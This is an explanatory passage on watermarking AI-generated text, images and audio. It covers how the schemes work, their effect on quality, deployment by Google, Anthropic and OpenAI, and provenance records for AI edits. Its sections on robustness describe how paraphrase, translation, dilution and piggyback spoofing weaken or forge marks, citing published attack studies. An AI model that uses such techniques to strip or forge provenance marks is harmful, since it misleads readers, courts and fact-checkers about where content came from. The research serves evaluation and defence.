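The winner's scores average 0.67 over the three rounds, compared with an expected 0.5 for a word chosen without the key. The detector averages the scores from all rounds for every token in a passage. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds because each round adds evidence, though later rounds add less.

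Before the seed is fixed, two different tokens are equally likely to get the higher score, so a tournament with two competitors per match preserves the probabilities of single tokens. To preserve the probabilities of whole answers as well, the software turns the watermark off whenever the same four preceding tokens have already occurred in the answer.

### Does it make the writing worse?

Google tested whether watermarking affects how live users rate responses. It sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked Gemini model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01 per cent and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02 per cent. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. In a test of a smaller Google model, raters compared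 watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and also found no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cover only the answers that people chose to rate, and an average over all requests could hide a loss of quality on one kind. Still, the result agrees with the mathematics, which allows for little loss.

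When Anthropic announced a watermark for its Claude models, John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, doubted that anybody could encode a signal in the choice of words without affecting the meaning. Aaronson replied in the comments of *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that there was never one original text to alter, because the software already drew one of many possible answers at random. Gruber's objection has some merit against the green list, which makes some words more likely than the model would. It fails against the other schemes unless someone can tell the keyed numbers from random ones.

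It is less clear which scheme leaves the strongest signal. Each of the three comparisons below comes from the developer of the scheme it favors. Dathathri and colleagues found SynthID-Text easier to detect than Aaronson's scheme, especially in predictable text. Sander and colleagues found that TextSeal, which builds on Aaronson's scheme, beat SynthID-Text. OpenAI reports that its new method "matched or exceeded" SynthID-Text and others, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

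### Facts, code and short passages

A keyed draw can leave a trace only where the model gives more than one word a chance of being chosen. Under Aaronson's scheme, a word with a probability of one half adds 1.5 to the detector's total on average, while a word with a probability of 1 adds 1, the same as a word in unmarked text. Entropy measures how uncertain the choice is, and it is zero when one word is certain. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) cites a proof by Aaronson in which the number of tokens needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, a bound under which text with half the entropy needs to be four times as long.

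Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, after which "Mathematica" is the only right next word, leaving little room for a signal. Proofreading also leaves little signal, since nearly all the words are the human writer's.

The flood caption is about 20 tokens long. If 65 per cent of them were on the green list, z would be only 1.3, too low for a detector set to avoid false positives to flag the sentence, even though a chatbot wrote all of it. The clause about 1998 would also carry little signal. When the model gives a date high probability, the watermark there is weak whether the date is right or wrong, so a watermark cannot show an editor which words most need checking.

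Opinions differ on how well code can carry a watermark. Anthropic expects code to carry a weaker one than most text, because choosing a different symbol may break the program, but expects a stronger one in the comments. Aaronson thinks most code has plenty of entropy, since a programmer can give a variable any name and write a + b or b + a. A reader of his blog objected that models imitate the conventions of the surrounding code and that many teams use tools that standardise spacing. Both could be right about different projects, and a watermark should be much easier to detect in a long program written in a loose style than in a short function written in a strict one.

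Progress in AI may weaken the watermark's signal. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further.

### Who marks text at the end of 2026

Google was the first to watermark text at scale, in its Gemini chatbot. It released its watermarking tool, SynthID-Text, as open source in October 2024 (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024), but Aaronson complains that Google heavily restricted who could check for Gemini's own watermark.

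Anthropic followed in August 2026 with a version of SynthID-Text, adopted to comply with the EU's AI Act. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models whose text carries the watermark in the company's own products, from the current Fable 5.2 back to Opus 3. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes temperature, top_p or top_k, the settings that control how randomly the model chooses each word.

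The detector for Claude's mark is in private preview. Only regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some companies that must check their own output can apply for access. This includes the newspaper but not its readers. A positive result means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but it does not identify the user. A negative result does not rule out another company's model, because each provider has its own key.

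OpenAI took longer to adopt a watermark. Aaronson recalls that its leaders decided against deploying his scheme, mainly because they feared customers would switch to a competitor that didn't use one. On 5 October 2026 the company announced that it would mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU within weeks. Sharma (2026) reported in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* that developers who build on OpenAI's models can turn the mark on anywhere in the world. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies "with significant limitations" and states that the company is offering the detector to researchers first.

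OpenAI's detector catches about 80 per cent of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1 per cent, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). That false positive rate is more than 300 times the rate at a threshold of z = 4.

Meta has published the code for TextSeal. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. People who run open models can choose whether to add a mark. In a comment on Aaronson's blog, Mahesh Balan described a plan at Claremont Graduate University to watermark a local model's output so that teachers can confirm students used that model and no other.

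### Can an outsider confirm the mark?

People without the watermark key mostly have to trust a provider's claim that it marks its text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to check whether Claude's text is marked, using only prompts and responses. The paper used a published test that asks a model to copy a sentence containing a run of digits and then name one of four fruits. In marked text, the preceding tokens set the watermark's seed, so changing the digits should change which fruit the model favours. Desyatirikov ran ten versions of the test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as marked, and found no sign of a watermark.

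Desyatirikov showed on an open model how this test could miss a working watermark. SynthID-Text skips repeated runs of tokens, and a provider's software might look for repeats in the prompt as well as the answer. The copied digits would then turn the watermark off at the word the test measures.

A redesigned test made the model assemble the digits itself. The probability of the favoured fruit now varied with the digits by 0.57 on Fable, but by only 0.07 and 0.12 on two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. The result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, because Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests and refused more often for some digits than for others. An open model with no watermark showed a similar variation, 0.59.

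The best evidence came after Anthropic added the two comparison models to its list of marked models, between late September and early November. One of them then developed a variation as large as Fable's, without any refusals. Such a change within one model is hard to explain without the watermark. But getting this evidence took months of work and a lucky change of policy, so a regulator who wants to verify marking should ask for access to the detector.

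### Pictures, sound and video

A picture can hold a much larger hidden signal than a caption because software can slightly change millions of pixel values without anyone noticing. A common design uses two neural networks. The encoder adjusts the pixels of a finished picture to carry a short string of bits, called the payload, and the decoder reads the payload back. Developers train the two together, cropping, blurring and compressing the picture between encoding and decoding, until the decoder can recover the payload and people can't see the encoder's changes.

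The payload can identify the generator or point to a stored manifest, whereas the text schemes above only indicate how likely it is that a particular key was used. Suppose a detector looks for one fixed 32-bit pattern, and the bits it reads from unmarked pictures are as random as coin tosses. If all 32 bits must match, about one unmarked picture in 4.3 billion will match by chance. If up to four bits can be wrong, so that the detector can still recognise damaged copies, about one in 100,000 will.

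An encoder that works on finished pictures can also mark photographs, such as the one with the painted-out van. But anyone who runs an open-source generator can skip that step. Other methods mark the picture during generation. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it into a picture, so a provider can use a key to choose the noise, much as it chooses random numbers for text. A detector can later estimate the noise from the picture. Developers can also train the generator to produce marked pictures, which makes the mark harder to leave out. In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson said he hoped to mark images at the level of their concepts, because marks in the pixels were too easy to remove.

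Audio encoders alter the waveform in ways too quiet to hear. Some decoders check each short stretch separately, so they can find a cloned sentence inside a genuine recording. A video can carry a mark in every frame, which lets the decoder combine many weak readings. Google announced SynthID for video in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (Google DeepMind, 2024).

Companies share more marking technology for images than for text. The Next Web reports that in May 2026 OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID to the pictures its models make, and that Google designed the mark to survive screenshots, resizing and compression. Anthropic attaches Content Credentials to the image files Claude produces but does not hide a watermark in the pixels, so a screenshot of a chart made by Claude does not carry those credentials.

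## How well watermarks survive editing and resist forgery

A watermark is robust if a detector can still find it after people have edited, shortened or reposted the content. It is unforgeable if nobody without the provider's key can add it to their own content. The case for disclosure assumes that watermarks have both properties, but making a watermark more robust tends to make it easier to misuse.

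Suppose a chatbot writes a 200-token notice about the flood that says the tap water is safe to drink, and 130 of the tokens are on the green list. Somebody then changes "safe" to "dangerous". Chance now determines whether that word and the next one are green, so the notice loses 0.3 green tokens on average. Its score, z, falls from 4.24 to 4.20, which is still above the threshold of 4, so the detector attributes the altered notice to the chatbot.

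Researchers call this piggyback spoofing. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) argues that robust watermarks make it inevitable, because changing a single word can make a whole text harmful or false. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) asks when an edited text counts as forged, since the original model still wrote most of the words. The answer depends on what people take a detection to mean. A detector that reports only that the chatbot was involved in the altered notice is right, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the chatbot wrote the warning.

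### How editing dilutes the signal

Suppose an editor keeps the first half of the original notice and replaces the other 100 tokens with her own words. About 65 of the tokens she keeps are green, and about 50 of her own are green by chance. G falls from 130 to 115, and z = (115 − 100) / √50 = 2.12. This is well below the threshold, so the detector no longer flags the notice, although a machine wrote half of it.

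Scattered changes weaken the watermark more than changes in a single block, because each token's colour depends on the token before it. If the editor replaces a random half of the tokens, only about 50 of the 200 positions keep both their original token and the one before it. G is then about 107.5 and z about 1.06. In a scheme that computes its seed from the previous four tokens, as in Google's published tests of SynthID-Text, only about six positions would keep their signal.

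Adding text also lowers the score, even if nobody changes the marked words. If the editor pastes the whole notice into an article with 2,000 tokens of human writing, z falls to 1.28. A detector could score each 200-token stretch separately and find the notice again. But that would take 11 tests instead of one, making a false positive somewhere in the article about 11 times as likely.

### Measured detection of edited text

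In *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) tested SynthID-Text on a small open model. They compared 200 watermarked passages with 200 human-written ones, each 200 tokens long. For each kind of edit, they picked the threshold that best balanced hits and errors, so the false positive rate differs from test to test.

Two other evaluations fixed the false positive rate at 1 per cent, which makes their results easier to compare. *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten text watermarks against twelve kinds of edit. For its main SynthID-Text results, a mid-sized open model wrote conclusions to academic papers. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 500 passages for each combination of two small open models and two sets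 of prompts, and scored the first 300 tokens of each passage.

The table gives the share of SynthID-Text passages that each team's detector caught. For Han and colleagues, the false positive rate is in brackets.

| Change to the text | Han and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (0%) | 99.8% | 100% |
| Synonyms | 82–98% (0.5–3.5%) | 91.9% | Not tested |
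| Paraphrase by a specialised model | 89.5–92% (12.5–23%) | 49.8–65.4% | 84.8–91.2% |
| Translation and back | 67.5–76% (3–22.5%) | 23.2% | 93.8–95.8% |
| Mixing with unmarked text | 98.5–99.5% (27–56.5%) | 3.9–82.9% | Not tested |

Replacing words with synonyms does little to impair watermark detection. Even when Han and colleagues replaced up to 70 per cent of the words, the detector caught 82 per cent of the passages. When they mixed watermarked passages with ten times as much human text, the detector caught nearly all of them but also flagged 53 per cent of the unmarked texts, so a positive result was very weak evidence of a watermark.

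The results for translation are hard to reconcile. Liang and colleagues detected 23 per cent of passages translated into French and back, while Feng and colleagues detected about 95 per cent. Feng and colleagues computed each seed from only one preceding token, so a changed word affected fewer of its neighbours, which may explain part of the gap. The teams also used different models, texts and translation software. SynthID-Text's robustness evidently varies, and Anthropic describes Claude's watermark only as a version of SynthID-Text, so these rates may not hold for Claude.

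Rewriting by a capable chatbot weakens watermarks more than the specialised paraphraser does. For each watermark they tested this way, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase 100 detected passages once, and detection fell below 30 per cent for all of the watermarks. Commercial watermarks may be fragile too. Rijo reported that detection of OpenAI's watermark drops to 17 per cent after a quarter of the words change, far below what the academic tests of synonym replacement would suggest for SynthID-Text.

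Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, examined whether watermark evidence would satisfy an American court. They tested an open-source version of SynthID-Text on 30 marked passages, and the detector missed 24 of them unedited. After paraphrasing, it missed 58 of 59 texts whose originals it had caught, and it flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4 per cent).

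The study is small, and those 59 paraphrases came from at most six original passages. Much of the high miss rate also comes from the detector's settings, which put 80 per cent of the unedited watermarked texts in an "uncertain" band around the threshold. The other teams, who set thresholds from their own data, caught almost all unedited passages. The study is therefore better evidence that a badly calibrated detector is useless than that the watermark itself is useless. But a court or a school might well use a detector with its default settings.

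All four teams used software to make the edits, so these rates only roughly indicate how often a watermark would survive changes by a human sub-editor or by a student who rewrites the weaker sentences of an essay.

### Pictures and sound

Watermarks in pictures should be tougher, because a picture can hold a much larger signal. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which makes the watermark, report in *SynthID-Image* (2025) that Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames. They found that a variant offered to outside partners beat the other published methods they tested in both picture quality and robustness to common changes.

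Outsiders have trouble testing such claims. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) points out that Google's detectors for images and audio return a yes-or-no answer without a score. A tester could still count how many altered copies the detector recognises, but couldn't see how close the others came to the threshold or how the detection rate would change at a different false positive rate.

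Individual cases suggest that the image watermark survives ordinary reposting. Annie Lab's fact-checkers found Google's mark in heavily reprocessed copies of a falsified picture, and AFP found it in the enhanced photograph of the pilot in Kuwait. These cases cannot establish a detection rate, because a fact-checker who finds no mark cannot tell whether the image ever had one.

### The impossibility theorem

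Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether better engineering could make watermarks impossible to remove. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the content. A weak watermark withstands only a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited number of words. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if four things are true:

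1. The detector rarely flags content that was made without the key.
2. The attacker can judge quality, meaning that they can tell whether a changed answer is still as good a response to the prompt.
3. The attacker can make small random changes, and each has at least some fixed chance of preserving quality.
4. These changes "mix". They can lead from any good answer to any other by way of good answers, and after a manageable number of them the result no longer depends on the starting point.

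The proof follows from the last condition. If the final answer doesn't depend on the marked answer, it doesn't depend on the key either. The detector then treats it like any other unmarked text and flags it only at its false positive rate, ε. In the simplest case, where every change preserves quality, if x is the prompt, y the marked answer, y′ the changed one and Q the measure of quality:

Pr[the detector misses y′, and Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y)] ≈ 1 − ε

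The theorem covers images as well as text, and it holds even if the attacker doesn't know the key or which scheme the provider uses. The attacker's new version must be as good as the original, but it doesn't have to mean the same thing. That is enough for a student, who needs only another essay that would earn the same grade. A propagandist who needs to make a particular false claim has less freedom, so the paraphrasing tests are more relevant to that case.

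Detectors are designed to meet the condition on false positives, since one that often flagged human work would be of little use. The condition on small changes holds in almost every case where a watermark is possible. It fails, for example, when a prompt has only one right answer, because any change would spoil the answer, but a provider can't watermark that answer either.

Judging quality and mixing are more doubtful. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both on three text watermarks, not including SynthID-Text. They compared AI judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 795 altered texts. The best judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, scored only 77 per cent on a combined measure of accuracy (F1). To test mixing, they took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which of the two the result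 came from. The models identified the right one in all 4,555 tests, though some tests required a stronger model. The attacks removed the watermark 26 per cent of the time, but only about 10 per cent of the time after excluding texts that volunteers judged to have lost quality.

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that watermarks are far more robust than the theory suggests. That is fair for the attacks they ran, but the mixing result matters less than it appears. Complete mixing is enough to remove a watermark but isn't necessary, because a text can keep its plot, argument and structure after losing the statistical pattern in its words. Their most successful combination of watermark and attack removed the mark from 75 per cent of the texts, including an estimated 49 per cent that lost it without losing quality.

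The judges' low accuracy may not last either. Zhang and colleagues predicted that their conditions would become easier to meet as models improve, and GPT-4o is now an old model. In their own experiments, they removed three text watermarks and two image watermarks with what they describe as minor loss of quality. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely, but that a rewrite replacing every word will, so the watermark is weak in the theorem's sense.

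### Forged marks

Piggyback spoofing requires text that is already watermarked. A forger who can imitate the watermark itself can add it to anything, including work made without AI.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) reviews several methods that have forged text watermarks. Some researchers learned to imitate green-list watermarks from a provider's outputs alone. Others forged a type of watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but they needed access to a detector that scored each sentence. Researchers have also proposed a statistical test to distinguish some forged texts from genuine ones.

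Attackers have also forged watermarks in pictures. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes attacks that transfer a mark from a marked picture to an unmarked one. One attack needed only a single marked example. Some of the attacked schemes hide the mark in the random noise from which a generator starts, so the mark is not tied to what the picture shows, and a forger can reproduce it in a picture of something else.

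Forgery lets people pass off human work as AI-made. An official who wanted to deny that a street had flooded could add a forged watermark to a photographer's picture of it. The detector would correctly report a watermark, and the public would conclude that the flood was invented. A rival could do the same to a student's essay or a witness's video. A detector's published false positive rate doesn't measure this risk, because it counts only accidental detections.

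Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" attacks for those that make authentic content look synthetic, or synthetic content look authentic. They warn that attackers can learn from a detector's answers, and recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before making a detector public. This creates a trade-off for oversight, because restricting the detector protects the watermark from forgers but prevents ordinary readers from checking for it.

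A digital signature inside the text would be much harder to forge, but it breaks too easily. Feng and colleagues tested one such scheme, Bileve, and found that the signature failed on 91 per cent of unaltered texts. The signature covered the model's original tokens, but the detector often split the finished text into different ones.

One watermark design hides two signals in every token. The robust signal takes its seed from the preceding token, and the fragile one from all the preceding text. An edit therefore spoils the fragile signal from that point on but leaves most of the robust one intact. If the detector finds only the robust signal, it reports that the text came from the model and was later changed.

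In one test, another AI model reversed the sentiment of marked passages within a limit on how many words it could change. A separate test replaced random tokens. With the false-alarm rate set at 1 per cent, the two-signal detector reported tampering in 89.5 to 100 per cent of the altered passages, compared with at most 13 per cent for ordinary SynthID-Text, which was judged by its single score. After paraphrasing, the two-signal design still linked 79 to 92 per cent of passages to the model.

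This method would catch the altered notice about tap water if the changed word came early. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the last sentence would disrupt too little of the fragile signal to be detected. The detector also doesn't distinguish a reversed meaning from a corrected comma, so it would report tampering nearly every time on text edited in a newsroom.

*DualGuard* (2025) describes another watermark designed to resist both rewriting and forgery. After GPT-4.1 rewrote or translated the texts, a marked text still scored higher than an unmarked one more than 95 per cent of the time. This measure (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't establish how many marked texts the detector would catch at a false positive rate low enough to justify accusing anyone.

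### Models that anyone can run

Some users can avoid adding a watermark, so they don't need to remove one. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, and anyone with a suitable computer can run it. The text watermarks described so far work in the software that draws each word, not in the parameters, so users who run the model with other software get unmarked text. This can also be true of images. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) notes that the watermark for the image generator Stable Diffusion is part of the sampling script published with the model.

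Training the model itself to produce the watermark helps against users who only run the model, but anyone who has the parameters can train the model further, which may weaken the watermark.

Open-weight models also make the impossibility theorem less important in practice. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker whose own models are weaker than the marked one. Someone with an unmarked model of similar quality can have it write a new text, so it doesn't matter to them how often Claude's or ChatGPT's watermark survives rewriting.

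Developers often train a new model on the output of an existing one, a practice called distillation. Tamim and Khan cite research in which traces of a watermark passed into the new model, so a detector might attribute an unmarked model's text to the marked one. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) adds that providers share no common standard. Anyone checking a text therefore has to run a separate detector for each provider, even though an evader has to defeat only one watermark.

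### Ordinary, careless use

Defenders of watermarking can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a watermark that catches careless use is worth having, because most people who use AI are not attackers. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that weak watermarks can make cheating and misinformation harder and can trace exact copies. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), the law professor Lilian Edwards likewise expects ordinary people to go along with automatic marks and unscrupulous people to evade them. She thinks the marks will probably stay effective in general consumer and commercial use, but she is doubtful about labelling duties, which she compares to the "hopeless history" of mandatory labels on spam.

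The evidence supports this reply best for pictures. Google's watermark was still in the falsified image that Annie Lab examined, even though the people who spread it wanted others to believe it. People who share a picture usually only crop or compress it, and image watermarks are built to withstand both changes.

The reply is weaker for text, because ordinary use includes the most damaging changes. Edwards observes that people continually edit, merge and reformat text for legitimate reasons. A journalist who pastes one chatbot paragraph into a long article unintentionally dilutes the watermark. Liang and colleagues detected SynthID-Text in only 4 per cent of cases when marked text made up a tenth of a document. A press officer who translates a statement with software that doesn't add a watermark may also lose the mark.

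Anthropic argues that it is debatable whether a completely rewritten text still counts as AI-generated. That may settle who deserves credit for the wording, but it doesn't help readers catch errors. An editor who rewrites the flood caption in her own words removes the watermark but leaves in the unsupported claim about 1998.

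## Telling AI editing apart from AI authorship

If a reporter gathers every fact in an article herself but has a chatbot translate it, the published article can still carry a strong AI watermark. The fourth claim in the case for disclosure is that a mark improves the judgement of the person who sees it. That is hard to achieve if the mark is the same whether AI corrected a comma or invented a fact.

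### How much changed, and how much it matters

| Job for the AI tool | How much it changes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling in a letter | A few words | A "corrected" surname belongs to somebody else |
| Translate a witness statement | Every word | One mistranslated verb changes the accusation |
| Summarise a reporter's own notes | Every word | The summary drops a "probably" |
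| Reduce noise in a night photograph | Nearly every pixel | The tool invents a number plate |
| Remove a bystander from a photograph | A small area | The bystander was a witness |
| Reformat a table of river levels | One digit, by mistake | Residents go home too early |

A faithful translation replaces every word and may need no correction at all, while the table needs urgent correction because of one digit.

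*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) quantifies how much AI editing changes a text. It defines the scope of the editing, Q, as the share of words affected, and the intensity, M, as the average size of the change to those words, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall amount of change is S = QM.

Suppose a chatbot asked only to tidy a 200-word flood notice changes the river level from 3.1 metres to 8.1. Q is 1/200, so S is at most 0.005. If another chatbot paraphrases the whole notice, changing 80 per cent of the words with an average intensity of 0.4 but keeping every fact, S is 0.32, at least 64 times as high. The measure handles deletions even worse. Bao and colleagues train their detector on labels that give a deleted word no score, because it has no position in the finished text, so dropping "not" from "the tap water is not safe to drink" would count as no editing.

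Knowing what the AI tool did, where it did it, and whether it added or removed information would help a reader more than a percentage of AI involvement, which would be a poor guide.

### Marking the missing van

Content Credentials, the signed records that software writes into a file, can hold most of this. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how a program should record an AI edit to an existing picture. For the flood photograph, the picture desk's record would open with an action that points back to the camera's file. A second action would then describe the edit, roughly like this:

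- **Action:** edited
- **Source type:** composite with AI-generated material
- **Region:** a rectangle 900 pixels wide and 700 high, starting at the left edge, 2,400 pixels from the top
- **Description:** delivery van replaced with generated floodwater

C2PA calls the third item a region of interest. A reader's software could use it to draw a box on the picture where the van used to be. If the photograph is 6,000 by 4,000 pixels, the box covers 2.6 per cent of it, and the reader can see that the rest of the flood is outside the box. This would also make it harder to discredit the whole of a genuine photograph by making one trivial AI edit to it.

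When the newspaper exports a copy of 1,200 by 800 pixels, a box that starts 2,400 pixels down lies below the bottom of the picture. C2PA therefore prefers percentages for files that somebody may rescale. The box would then start 60 per cent of the way down and measure 15 by 17.5 per cent at any size. But if the newspaper crops off the top quarter, the van's old place begins 47 per cent of the way down, and a box at 60 per cent is too low unless the publishing software recalculates it.

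Regions can also be circles or polygons, and they work in other media. C2PA's examples include three AI-written paragraphs in a PDF, a phrase replaced between seconds 68 and 72 of a song, and a speaker's face that AI replaced for 14.5 seconds of a video.

C2PA recommends that programs record which region of a picture they changed, but a record without a region is still valid, and some editing tools do not work in clearly defined areas. A missing region therefore doesn't mean that AI changed the whole picture.

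Marking the edited region is nearly useless for noise reduction because the region would cover the entire frame, so the reader depends on the name of the action. The example of AI enhancement in C2PA's guide pairs the action "enhanced" with the source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", which the guide defines as content that a model created entirely. The full record shows that the program started from an existing file, but a platform that reads only the source type could label a cleaned-up photograph as AI-made.

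A newer, optional part of the record can hold a "human oversight level", such as "prompt_guided", which describes how much a person steered the AI during generation. It is not evidence that anyone checked the result.

### What a text watermark can express

A text watermark can't record which actions were taken or which regions were changed. Anthropic acknowledges that its mark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". Under the green-list scheme, the mark is much fainter after proofreading than after translation. Suppose 65 per cent of the words a chatbot chooses are green, compared with 50 per cent of a person's, and an article is 500 tokens long. If the chatbot proofreads the article and changes ten tokens, it adds about 1.5 extra green ones, so z = 1.5 / √125 = 0.13. Even this is an overestimate, since a misspelt word usually has only one correct spelling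 and the chatbot can't favour a green alternative. If the chatbot translates the article, it chooses all 500 tokens and adds about 75 extra green ones, so z = 75 / √125 = 6.7, far above the threshold of 4. A summary of the reporter's own notes would score about as high as a translation of the same length, but the altered river level would leave no detectable trace.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams that use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own press releases could add an AI signature to them. This risk is real for translated releases but small for those Claude only tidied.

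Detectors that judge text by its style can give more detailed answers than a watermark, though less certain ones. Bao and colleagues aligned human texts with AI-edited versions, labelled the words that had changed, and trained a model to find such words without seeing the original. Given one edited and one unedited word chosen at random, the model ranks the edited one higher 88.5 per cent of the time. It is much worse at estimating how large a substitution was, and its estimates correlate only weakly with the reference values (0.38).

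No single detector seems to work well across human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that one classifier distinguished AI-edited from AI-generated text with 93 per cent accuracy, but human from AI-edited text with only 70 per cent. Two versions of another detector, EditLens, were better at distinguishing human from AI-edited text (88 to 93 per cent) than AI-edited from AI-generated text (66 to 78 per cent).

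Detectors set to avoid false accusations miss most editing. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) describes a test in which AI edited human-written peer reviews at four levels. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, two detectors flagged at most 2.5 per cent of the reviews at the three lower levels, including the one called "extensive". At the highest level, one detector flagged 61 per cent and the other 9 per cent.

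### Office documents and program code

Most AI editing at work happens in files that several people keep changing. Microsoft (2026) describes three layers of marks in Microsoft 365, its office software. If a council officer asks Copilot, the built-in AI assistant, to create a flood report in Word, the new file can carry a Content Credential. That credential may disappear when a colleague corrects a paragraph, because the C2PA standard does not yet support continuous editing by several people in Office.

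The second layer is Microsoft's own provenance marker, a long identifying number inside the file that does survive editing and co-authoring. But it indicates only that somebody created or edited the document with AI-enabled software. Microsoft cautions that it doesn't mean AI wrote everything in the file, or any specific part. The third layer is the watermark in any text the model generated. The second layer holds up best during ordinary office work but provides the least information, and none of the three would help an auditor find one altered figure in a spreadsheet.

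Tracked changes show the auditor each insertion and deletion, but only until somebody accepts them. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes an experimental editor, InkSync, that keeps track of AI text after the writer has accepted it. A separate audit view highlights all the AI text in the latest version of the document, using yellow for edits that add new information and grey for the rest. The AI model itself labels which edits add information, and a manual check of 200 edits agreed with its labels 97.5 per cent of the time.

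This colour scheme reflects the importance of an edit better than any measure of how much the AI changed. In the flood caption, the clause about 1998 would be yellow and a corrected comma grey. The scheme would miss an edit that only removes "not", because that leaves no AI text to highlight.

Programmers already keep detailed edit histories. They save changes as "commits", each with a short note, and send them to colleagues for review as a "pull request". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses three places to disclose AI use: a label on the pull request, a structured line in the commit note, and a marker in the editing program. A single request can mix a person's outline, an AI agent's code and tests, and the person's later repairs, so a label on the whole request doesn't show who did what. Marking every line is more precise but clutters the screen. If the marks vanish when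 the team merges the code into the main version, the result is "a confident but incomplete history".

Some tools also keep a record of the prompts behind each change. Programmers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) disagreed about whether this would help reviewers. One said it would help them decide "which sections to look at more". Another didn't much care where code came from if it worked and looked good, but was annoyed when AI code got mixed with their own unsaved work.

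### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In May 2024 Meta began labeling posts "Made with AI", based partly on standard signals in the files. Photographers soon found the label on their own pictures. According to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*, PetaPixel's tests showed that using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger the label.

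Meta conceded that the label had not always matched people's expectations and changed it to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) objected that the new wording would still punish photographers who retouched in Photoshop. According to its help pages, Meta now puts no label on posts with signals of AI modification, but viewers can find the information under a post's options.

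This rule exempts both the photographer who removed a speck and the newspaper that removed a van. Meta's earlier label did not reflect how much AI had changed. Its replacement separates modified from generated content, but neither label reflects whether the change matters.

Broadcasters fear the same problem under European law. The EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) warns that a broad definition of "deepfake" in draft EU guidelines would lead to "systematic over-labelling" of trusted media.

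### Who bears the cost of a yes-or-no mark

Some people have better reasons than others to use AI on their writing. Mike Masnick argued on Techdirt that a mark meaning only "some AI was used on this" is too crude, because it groups non-native English speakers and some disabled people with those who use AI badly. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* contrasts a student who submits an unchanged chatbot essay with a researcher who is a non-native English speaker. A watermark doesn't show how much the AI influenced the ideas in either text.

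*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that people assumed such headlines were entirely the work of AI, with no human supervision. The obvious reply to Masnick is that a more precise label could correct that assumption.

But a precise disclosure may not remove the stigma of using AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) summarises thirteen earlier experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less even when they said they had used it only for proofreading. An accurate note such as "translated by AI from the author's own text" might therefore still reduce readers' trust in the author.

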